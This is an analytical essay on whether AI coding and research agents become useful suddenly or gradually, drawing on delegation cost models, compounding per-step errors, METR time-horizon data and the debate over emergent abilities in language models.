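# Whether AI becomes useful suddenly: coding, mathematics and research tasks

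## What would count as a sudden gain in usefulness

AI coding agents are programs in which a language model writes software, runs it and fixes it with little human help. In the last weeks of 2025, many programmers reported that these agents had quickly become reliable enough for everyday work. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, wrote that the newest models had improved only incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line". Many mathematicians described a similar change over the following months.

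Measurements of the same models show a much less sudden change. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, followed the leading models through 2025 and found a rate of increase "consistent with historical trends". Both accounts can be accurate if they concern different quantities. This difference is easy to miss because people usually call what happened an "inflection point". In mathematics, that means the point where a curve starts bending the other way, but people in this debate use it for at least four separate events.

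### Capability and usefulness

Capability is what a system can do on given tasks, usually measured by its success rate under stated conditions. Usefulness is what a person gains by using the system for real work, minus the time and effort spent instructing it, checking its output and fixing its mistakes.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, worked through these costs for a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is not good enough. If a share w of attempts is good enough, the expected time in minutes is

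model's running time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404.

The running time is only a few minutes, so delegation saves time when w × 404 exceeds roughly 109, or when w is above about 27%. GPT-4o had some capability on these tasks, with graders preferring its work to the human expert's 12.5% of the time, but delegating to it in this way would have slowed the expert to 0.87 times the unaided speed. The later o4-mini, at 29.1%, gave 1.02 times, and GPT-5, at 39%, gave 1.12 times. The calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which would raise the w needed to save time, and the expert's growing skill at prompting and reviewing, which would lower it.

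The break-even success rate is roughly the time needed to check the work divided by the time needed to do it, so it varies widely between tasks. A verifiable task is one whose result a person or a program can check quickly and reliably. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives formal code verification and mathematical proofs as examples. If a check takes seconds, even a low success rate can save time. But METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own measurements, says a success rate of 98% or more is needed for some tasks where errors have serious consequences and are hard to spot.

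A high capability score does not show that a model is useful either. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none of them, including the two that led Epoch AI's capabilities index, met its standard for an employee. That standard is stricter than break-even, since a tool can save time without being fit to replace a colleague.

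### Agents, reasoning models and time horizons

An agent here is a model that works in a loop with tools, such as a code editor and a terminal, until it judges the task done. A reasoning model is one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Much of that training is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that because the method needs a dependable score, it has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction.

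METR measures an AI agent's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. An agent with a two-hour horizon at the 50% rate should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent typically finishes several times faster than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

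### Four events with one name

A **jump in capability** is a rise in scores between one model and the next that is far larger than the earlier trend over time predicts. A possible case appears in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which gives the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete to a standard a paying client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% when the benchmark came out. Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3%, and Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The step to Fable 5 is the larger one in percentage points but the smaller one as a ratio, because the score nearly doubled after more than tripling. The newer agents also had better supporting software, which may account for some of the gains.

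A **trend break** is a lasting change in the speed of progress. Distinguishing one from noise takes several releases before and after the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports both a trend break and a jump. On three of four measures, reasoning models started from a higher level than their predecessors and then improved two to three times as fast. In a related analysis, Epoch AI estimates that progress accelerated in April 2024 on its capability index and in October 2024 on METR's time horizon, more than a year before programmers reported an abrupt change. A faster trend brings every later milestone forward, but this one does not by itself explain why so many people noticed a change in November 2025.

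AI can cross a **usefulness threshold** without any change in how fast its capability improves. The threshold is the level of capability at which handing over a task starts to save time. Below it, usefulness stays at zero, because people can stop using a tool that loses them time. Above it, usefulness begins to rise. The models in *GDPval* show such a crossing between 12.5% and 29.1%.

Behaviour can change much more sharply than benefit at this point. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses a probability d of giving a task to the AI and an amount of effort s for checking the result. The worker's net benefit comes out as

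U = f(s) × d + g,

where g is the value of doing the work by hand and f(s) is the extra value, positive or negative, of delegating with checking effort s. For any fixed s this is a straight line in d, so the best choice lies at one end. If f is negative even at the best level of checking, the worker delegates nothing; if it is positive, everything. A tiny improvement in the AI that moves f from just below zero to just above it turns a worker who does everything by hand into one who delegates every task of that kind. But f is still close to zero there, so the switch brings the worker almost no immediate gain. The flip also depends on the straight line: when the model includes a cost that rises with the square of d, the worker moves over gradually.

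Even if each person has a threshold for adopting the tools, a whole profession can switch within weeks only if many of those thresholds lie close together or something else brings people to the tools at the same time.

A **surge in adoption** shows up in counts of users, hours or finished work rather than in success rates, and it can be steep even when the models stay the same. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, points to the Christmas break of 2025, when people too busy to experiment during working weeks had time to try the new models. A rise in output can reflect both adoption and new ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, over three and a half times the monthly record from before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The count alone doesn't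 show whether AI got better at finding bugs or more people were looking for them.

### How small errors compound

Long tasks are another reason to expect steep changes. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability q regardless of how the others went. Each step multiplies the chance of success by q, so the chance that the whole task succeeds is qⁿ.

| Success per step (q) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | Longest task with at least an even chance |
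|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 6 steps |
| 0.97 | 74% | 22% | 0.2% | 22 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 13% | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 692 steps |

Improving accuracy from 97% to 99% per step barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it raises the success rate on a 50-step task from 22% to 61%. The last column gives the task length n at which the success rate, qⁿ, equals one half, so n = ln(0.5)/ln(q). When errors are rare, n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − q, so halving the error rate doubles that length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show that task length can grow exponentially while gains in single-step accuracy shrink.

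The rule makes change steep, though less steep than the users reported. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies it to METR's data by treating each minute of human work as a step with a constant risk of failure. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work then has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this assumption, raising the success rate on a given task from 10% to 90% requires the time horizon to double about four and a half times. At one doubling every four months, the pace that Newsroom America gives for METR's plot, that would take about a year and a half. A single release worth one doubling would raise the success rate on a task from 25% to 50%, or from 50% to 71%. That could carry a task past its threshold, but it would not take an agent from almost always failing at a task to reliably completing it.

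Independence here means that success or failure at one step does not change the odds at the next. The formula also assumes that q stays constant and that errors are never repaired. The last assumption fails for an agent that corrects itself. If an agent fails at 3% of steps but notices and fixes two thirds of those failures, for example by running tests, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error. It then completes a 50-step task 61% of the time instead of 22%, the same improvement as if it had learned to fail at only 1% of steps in the first place.

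Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running total as words arrived one at a time. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. This happened with larger models too, but not with Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Reasoning could therefore have improved performance on long tasks more than on short ones.

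Real agents also depart from the constant-risk rule because their risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) found this by reanalysing METR's data, and Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With Hamilton's typical estimate, an agent that succeeds half the time at one length succeeds about 35% of the time at twice that length, where the simple rule gives 25%, and about 63% of the time at half that length, where the rule gives 71%. Success on a fixed task also improves more slowly, and takes more than seven doublings of the agent's 50% success length to rise from 10% to 90%. The risk may decline partly because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest. A user who learns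 which tasks the agent always completes gains far more than an average success rate near 50% suggests.

Outside software, the link between a task's length and a model's success may be weaker still. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), experienced workers judged model output on thousands of tasks from across the labour market, and success varied relatively little with how long a task takes. If that holds widely, models improve on short and long tasks together, and there is less reason to expect whole classes of work to become feasible at once.

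### Where the three views part

There are three competing explanations for AI's apparent jump in usefulness in late 2025. On the threshold view, capability rose steadily, and many valuable tasks became worth delegating to AI at about the same time. On the yardstick view, whether there appears to be a jump depends on the measure chosen. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that calling any model a big leap requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI. On the third view, progress itself sped up, and users noticed the results.

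One disagreement is over whether capability departed from its earlier trend, and when. The threshold view could be right even if capability stayed on trend. Those who think progress sped up have to show that it departed, and to explain the gap between 2024 and the reports of November 2025. On the yardstick view, anyone trying to settle this must first check whether a finding of "steady" or "sudden" would still hold if capability were measured in ratios instead of percentage points, or on whole tasks instead of single steps.

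These views also lead to different expectations for research, which depends heavily on judging which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing when no quick check exists. When METR had models design new evaluations for its researchers, Newsroom America reports, the staff considered none of them useful. A believer in thresholds can read this as a sign that models have not yet reached the threshold for research, which is higher because research takes so much work to check. A proponent of the yardstick view would ask how much the designs had improved while all of them still scored zero. For those who think progress sped up, the question is whether the acceleration extends to work that no program can score. Epoch AI found the acceleration on three measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

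## The view that usefulness arrives at a threshold

Willison wrote in January 2026 that coding agents had crossed an invisible capability line, beyond which "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems open up". On this view, a small improvement in the model can make a large difference to its user.

The idea predates these agents. One Useful Thing's *Gradually, then Suddenly*, a newsletter article from mid-2024, compares AI to digital cameras, which stayed niche until their resolution roughly matched a Polaroid's, then took over the market within a couple of years. When its author asked GPT-4 to copy the data out of an old chart, the results were useless. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet later did the job almost flawlessly, and the author planned to use AI for such work from then on.

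Not everyone who noticed a change in late 2025 held this view. In a report that Willison collected, the programmer Max Woolf described a jump in capability, calling Opus 4.5 and its successors "an order of magnitude better" than coding models only months older. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", which could describe either a jump or a threshold.

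### Three inflection points in twelve months

In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) looked back on Claude Opus 4.5 a year after Anthropic released it on 24 November 2025. Before that model, he had not used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every day, because he had to correct it too often for it to clearly speed him up. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code's first result was usually right on the problems he faced daily. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models improved its Codex agent in much the same way. Willison spent December experimenting and was ready to use the agents for real work in January.

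He places the next inflection point in June and July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. He then had to supply less, because models of this class, given a goal and the right tools, keep trying things until the problem is solved. To track down a display glitch in Safari for him, Fable built its own screenshot tool and a local logging server.

The inflection point of September and October was in 3D modelling and games. In August Fable 5 had built him a heist game that looked right but "played really poorly", and in September he still told an audience that designing a fun game took a human. Then he asked Opus 5.5 to make a dull strategy game much more fun. The agent spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining. The games and instructions differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the newer model.

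He could not decide whether Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, was a fourth inflection point or another incremental improvement. It was helping him clear problems he had put off for years, and its taste seemed to match his own.

Willison did not recognise the November 2025 change when it happened. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025), he describes a weekend with a preview of the model, which did most of the work on a large set of changes across 39 files. When the preview expired, he went back to the older Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace". On 31 December, his review of the year, *2025* (Willison, 2025), still named February's release of Claude Code as the year's most impactful event. In May 2026, he wrote in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) that agents had gone "from often-work to mostly-work",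 and that this had taken a little while to become clear.

The delay is evidence against a very large jump in capability, because two days of demanding work would probably have revealed one. It fits better with a moderate gain in reliability. Suppose an agent's success rate on some kind of task rises from 50% to 71%, the gain from one doubling of its time horizon under the constant-risk rule. By a standard statistical calculation, a user would need to try about 80 tasks with each model to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and this could easily take weeks.

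But because of the delay, people may also remember the change as more sudden than it was. *Gradually, then Suddenly* recommends keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do, and trying them again on each new model. Willison had kept such a list but admitted on the day of the release that he had stopped maintaining it.

### A cost model of delegation

Willison's complaint about the earlier agents was that correcting them took too much time. A simple model shows how that can make a tool useless even when it often succeeds. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, instructing the AI and checking its work costs c minutes, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes failed tasks by hand, the average saving is

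pT − c.

The usefulness threshold therefore lies at p = c/T. This is the *GDPval* calculation in general form.

One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* applies the same reasoning to a seven-hour task that the AI has a 72% chance of doing successfully and that takes an hour to check. It estimates an average saving of three hours, which matches the formula if writing the prompt and waiting take about another hour. If a task takes an hour by hand and half an hour to check, the AI must succeed more than half the time before delegating saves anything.

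If instructing the AI and checking its work takes 15 minutes on a one-hour task, the AI has to complete more than a quarter of such tasks to be worth using. In the table, each task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and the compounding rule qⁿ converts reliability per step into the chance of completing the whole task. The last column is for a user who keeps asking for new attempts until one works.

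| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Minutes saved, one attempt | Minutes saved, retrying until it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 22% | none (a loss of 2) | none (a loss of 9) |
| 98% | 36% | 7 | 19 |
| 99% | 61% | 21 | 35 |
| 99.5% | 78% | 32 | 41 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 42 | 44 |

With one attempt, the threshold is a success rate of about 97.3% per step. Just above it, the user saves only seconds, and each further tenth of a percentage point saves a little under a minute more. Usefulness therefore stays at zero up to the threshold and then climbs from zero without a jump.

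The time saved grows fairly quickly by the standards of AI progress. If the error rate per step halves every four months, which matches the pace Newsroom America gives for time horizons, an agent that starts with a 97% success rate per step goes from wasting two minutes per task to saving 13 after four months, 26 after eight and 35 after a year. A single release could therefore bring the first 15-minute improvement. Users would welcome that, but it is a much smaller change than going from "didn't work" to "works".

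Improvement was even more gradual in *GDPval*. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the performance of OpenAI's models rose roughly linearly over time, and past the break-even point the estimated speed with one attempt rose only slightly.

*step changes from steady progress*, a short online note, gives a more dramatic account. It points out that success against a fixed rival follows an S-curve, so a challenger can improve for a long time with little effect on its win rate until it nears the rival's strength. Chess engines gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale, and according to the note a grandmaster who had won nine games in ten was losing nine in ten a decade later. Even on an S-curve, though, the transition can be slow. By the standard Elo formula, a swing of that size takes about 760 points, or some 15 years at that pace.

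The model also limits the saving in the example to at most 45 minutes, however reliable the AI becomes, because the user still spends 15 minutes on instructing and checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the same kind of limit for *GDPval*. With GPT-5's speed and the measured review times, perfect drafts would make the experts at most 3.6 times faster.

Once AI is well past the threshold for a kind of task, further gains must come from a lower c or from new kinds of task. Willison's later inflection points fit this. Fable 5 needed less instruction, Opus 5.5 added game design as a new kind of task, and Fable 5.2's apparent taste would reduce the need for corrections.

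### What could turn the kink into something closer to a jump

Retrying until an attempt succeeds makes the time saved rise faster above the threshold. If each attempt takes time c and succeeds with probability p, the average time to a success is c/p, and the saving is T − c/p. The threshold stays at p = c/T, but just above it the saving grows T/c times as fast as with one attempt, or four times as fast in the example. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate in *GDPval* that an expert who keeps retrying GPT-4o would work at 0.46 times the unaided speed, and one who keeps retrying GPT-5 at 1.39 times. These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. Retrying wastes time on tasks an agent always fails, and METR found many such tasks for its GPT-5 agent.

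A user who comes to trust the agent may also check less, which lowers c just as p rises. Lijo works out how much checking makes sense. Finding an error takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ). Let r be the share of drafts with an error, and r₀ the share below which checking costs more than it saves. The best checking time is then

V = κ × ln(r/r₀)

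when r is above r₀, and zero otherwise. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a tenfold fall in the error rate cuts checking by about 11.5 minutes. The time shrinks smoothly to zero, so a user who followed this rule would see a steeper climb but still no jump.

Actual checking may change more abruptly. Lijo had an AI model review draft briefs, each containing nine financial figures. The model was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, which made a full check worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. It almost always checked either every figure or none. When told that 2% of drafts contained an error, it skipped checking three times in four, and when told 10% or more, it always checked every figure.

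If people behaved in the same way, a slight improvement in a model would eliminate 27 minutes of checking almost at once, and users would measure a jump in speed. But at the 4.5% point, skipping the check also adds an expected 27 minutes of later damage, so the total benefit would barely change.

Trust can also exceed what the evidence supports. When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong and the true figure was 30%, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. Under the stated assumptions, those errors wasted 135 minutes per brief. The experiment tested only one AI reviewer and no people, but it shows why a report of sudden time savings should include a count of mistakes. Justified trust takes longer to build. In Lijo's main example, where a missed error wastes ten hours, a user needs to check 352 drafts in a row without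 finding an error before it is reasonable to stop checking.

People who run several agents at once can also avoid sitting idle while each one works. Suppose the 15 minutes of instructing and checking come with 20 minutes of waiting. For someone who watches the agent, c is 35 minutes, and an agent with 99% reliability per step saves about one minute. If the person does other work during the wait, the same agent saves 21 minutes. By the end of 2025 Willison was starting several tasks at once, often from his phone. He also ran agents without approving each action, which he said "feels like a completely different product". Nothing had gone wrong yet, but he recognized how easily that can make unsafe habits seem normal. An agent has to be fairly reliable before people will leave it alone, so a modest gain in reliability can bring a larger change in how they work.

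Because a new workflow takes time to learn, the benefit of AI does jump at a threshold, at least for the individual. Suppose learning to work with agents takes 20 hours, and a programmer wants to recover that time within 120 tasks. The switch makes sense only once the agent saves ten minutes per task. A programmer who waits until then goes from saving nothing to saving ten minutes per task after learning the new workflow. Free time lowers this barrier, which is why the Christmas break in *November Inflection* matters. However, not all the experiments lasted, and Willison said in his May talk that he had quietly retired quite a few of his own holiday projects.

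### If everyone has a different threshold

People differ in how fast they work and how well they check AI output, and tasks differ in length. AI therefore starts being useful at different points for different people and tasks, so its total usefulness across many of them rises smoothly.

In Huang and colleagues' model, people who work quickly by hand start delegating later, while people who are good at spotting errors start sooner. Two people who differ only slightly can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, with one delegating everything and the other nothing. This could help explain why capable programmers disagreed about the same tools, but it also implies that they should not all have switched at the same time.

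The dates people give vary. Creative Flurries' *Coding agents have crossed a chasm* (2025), a developer's blog post, announced the change in June 2025, five months before Opus 4.5. In an online discussion of *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, one commenter placed the big change for security researchers in spring 2026. Another found that the latest models still struggled to build a game, months before Willison saw game design become practical. The win rates in *GDPval* also varied by task. They were highest on tasks of under two hours, fell as tasks got longer, and differed widely between industries.

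One reply is that fast progress means different thresholds are reached close together. In the 50-step example, someone who needs two hours to do the task by hand gains from an agent that fails at up to 4.1% of steps, while someone who needs 30 minutes gains only once the rate falls to 1.4%. If the error rate halves every four months, these thresholds are only about six months apart. Differences in task length spread the change out more. With the original figures, a 10-step task is worth delegating at an error rate of 13% and a 200-step task at 0.7%, a gap of about 17 months.

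This reply depends on the speed of progress. If error rates halved every seven months, the pace Willison's review of 2025 quotes from METR, the gaps would grow to about 11 and 30 months. The threshold view therefore relies partly on the view that progress sped up.

Many uses can also reach their thresholds together because they depend on the same ability. *step changes from steady progress* gives the example of horses. Engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, with little effect on horses for the first 120 years, and then 90% of the horses disappeared within a generation. People had wanted horses only for pulling power, so they had no use for them once engines supplied it more cheaply. Everyday programming may likewise depend on a common ability, such as noticing one's own mistakes and continuing without supervision. If so, an improvement in that ability would make many tasks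 worth delegating at the same time. This is a plausible guess, but none of the personal reports tests it.

A third reply, which has better support, is that people changed their habits at the same time even though their thresholds differed. Willison describes many people trying the tools over the same holidays and going into January ready to use them. Some of them could have gained from the tools months earlier but had not found time to learn them. This explains the timing well, but it attributes the change partly to the holidays, which could have had the same effect if capability had jumped.

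### If an inflection point comes every few months

Writers have named more inflection points than Willison's three in twelve months. Willison (2026) himself, in the May post *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, also called April 2026 "a new inflection point", though his November list leaves it out. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) calls the release of OpenAI's o3 in early 2025 "the obvious point of inflection". If inflection points are this frequent, the term may describe only fast, steady progress.

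AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers a stricter test. It measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the previous rate of progress. In 2007, chess programs made an improvement that would have taken a little over five years at the earlier rate. If AI models' time horizons have been doubling every four months, a new model that doubles its predecessor's time horizon after four months shows no discontinuity by this test, no matter how much it changes its users' work.

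A defender of the threshold view can accept that result, because the view predicts frequent crossings if capability rises quickly and tasks have different thresholds. In January 2026 Willison said only that the models had improved incrementally, although in his November post he wrote more boldly of inflection points in their "abilities". The term "inflection point" is still informative if it is tied to a particular kind of work, such as everyday code fixes, open-ended goals or game design.

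If this reply is right, November 2025 was one threshold crossing among many. It stands out because it involved the ordinary work of so many programmers, and so many of them tried the tools at the same time. The reply also makes the view hard to refute, since any release that people like can afterwards count as a crossing. Records made in advance would make the view easier to test. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, Willison asked AI companies to publish prompts that had failed on their previous model and succeeded on the new one. Such examples would show which tasks had become possible, and repeated trials that recorded checking time would show which had become worth handing over.

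## The view that the jump lies in the yardstick

The yardstick view attributes the apparent jump of late 2025 to the choice of measure. It comes from a dispute that began in 2022 over whether language models gain abilities abruptly as they get larger. Most of the models studied were far weaker than today's, and researchers compared them by size or training instead of release date. The results therefore apply to coding agents only by analogy, but they show how much the choice of measure can matter.

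### The emergent-abilities dispute

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed dozens of examples. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

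A flat score could mislead even a model's developers. When GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings in context, its developers suggested that its basic design might be the cause. PaLM, a later model without the design changes they proposed, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Their explanation starts from a model's loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the correct next piece of text. If the loss per digit is ℓ, the model gets a digit right with probability p = exp(−ℓ). By the compounding rule, it gets a whole answer of L digits right with probability

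p^L = exp(−Lℓ),

while the expected number of wrong digits is L(1 − p). The table applies these formulas to five-digit answers from six imaginary models, each with half the loss of the one before.

| Loss per digit | Chance that a digit is right | Expected wrong digits out of five | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
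| 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.2 | 78% |

The number of wrong digits falls most between the first two models, but both get so few answers completely right that they look almost equally bad by that measure. On a test of 100 questions, the first would nearly always score zero. Gaps in size between models make the rise look even steeper. If only the second and fifth models existed, the score would jump from 2% to 61%. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

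They gave these models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they counted only fully correct answers, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of pieces of text one would have to add, delete or change to get the correct answer. On this measure, performance improved gradually with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

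The pattern extended beyond arithmetic. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier list had labelled emergent appeared under two measures. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only when the model ranks the right option first. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump on purpose. They took small image-compression networks whose errors shrank smoothly with size, counted an image as reconstructed only if its error fell below a chosen cutoff, and got a curve much like the published examples of emergence.

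In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) question whether the smoother measure captures skill at arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9724 and a model answers 2724, token edit distance can count one small error, although the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that the curves from the larger test sets look smooth partly because the vertical axis is logarithmic. On some of these problems, accuracy still rose from under 10% to nearly 100% between the last two models.

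Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the "choice of metric". The paper says more cautiously that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages and that models may still have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring can make small, compounding gains look like emergence. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model gives a single short answer with no steps to compound.

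### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve sets of questions, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

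For the exam questions, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the right option. This measure is continuous, but it too began to improve only after the loss fell below a threshold. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, improved earlier. However, a model that is only guessing can improve its Brier score by becoming less confident. This weakens one part of the mirage argument, because Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to make jumps disappear in LaMDA, another family of models.

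Du and colleagues found that scores began to rise once the loss fell below 2.2, but the rise was gradual, much like that of usefulness past its threshold in the simple cost model of delegation. Loss also does not always determine when an ability appears. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Elhady and colleagues trained two copies of a model further on Basque text, adding some English for one of them. Both became equally good at predicting Basque, but only the copy also trained on English suddenly gained eight percentage points on test questions.

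Another experiment from 2025 suggests why a real jump might occur. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical model size, or a critical share of biographies, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that point it began to learn them, and the change was also visible in the loss. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it wherever it reduces the loss most. Once the model is large enough, using some of that capacity on the biographies reduces the loss more than using all of it on the web text.

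Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation based on chance in training, which fits neither side of the original dispute. A random seed sets a model's starting values and the order of its data, but researchers usually plot only one training run per model size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each size on addition problems with numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the seed, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

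At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that handled them badly. As size increased, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, while the average accuracy and the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually. A plot of a single seed could therefore show a sudden breakthrough or a nearly straight line. The two groups remained when exact matches were replaced with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any one piece of the answer.

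The models also needed a minimum size. Single-layer models never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, but most runs failed until the models were considerably larger.

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset each model's final layers to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing, and above 20%, all of them scored around that level or higher. Every copy of the larger model already scored around the guessing level or higher at 10%.

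The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, so the scoring rule alone did not cause it. But the copies that scored near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, and many of the successful ones had learned little beyond it. It is unknown whether frontier models vary as much from one training run to another.

Averaging can hide abrupt changes as well as create them. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. That agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues, but one would also expect it if individual models jumped at different sizes. In another study the survey describes, Wu and Lo divided test questions by difficulty. As models grew, they first got worse at the hard questions and better at the easy ones, and later both trends reversed. The two trends cancelled out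 at first, so the overall score stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the suddenness of emergent abilities "contested". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside single training runs. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that debates over measures miss this deeper issue, because emergence concerns how a network's parts work together. Havlík may be right about emergence, but a user deciding whether to delegate a task needs to know only how well the system performs.

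### Which measure matters to a user

Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* replies to the mirage argument with an example. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but being closer doesn't help that person. If the user needs the whole answer to be right, the all-or-nothing score measures what the user gets. An underlying quantity that improves smoothly may explain the rise in that score, but the rise is still real for that user.

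*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about policy, where the measure people care about may be inherently discontinuous. A government worried about malicious software, for example, would care far more about whether a program can break into a system than about how many of its lines are correct.

Many tasks fall between these cases, because a person can repair a partly correct result. Which measure matters then depends on how long the repair takes. In the earlier example, a 50-step task takes 60 minutes by hand, or 15 minutes to instruct the AI and check its work. One user has to redo the whole task if anything is wrong, while another finds every faulty step during the check and fixes each in five minutes.

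| Success per step | Expected faulty steps | Minutes saved if any fault means starting again by hand | Minutes saved if each fault takes five minutes to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 7.5 | none (a loss of 15) | 8 |
| 90% | 5 | none (a loss of 15) | 20 |
| 95% | 2.5 | none (a loss of 10) | 33 |
| 97% | 1.5 | none (a loss of 2) | 38 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 21 | 43 |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 42 | 45 |

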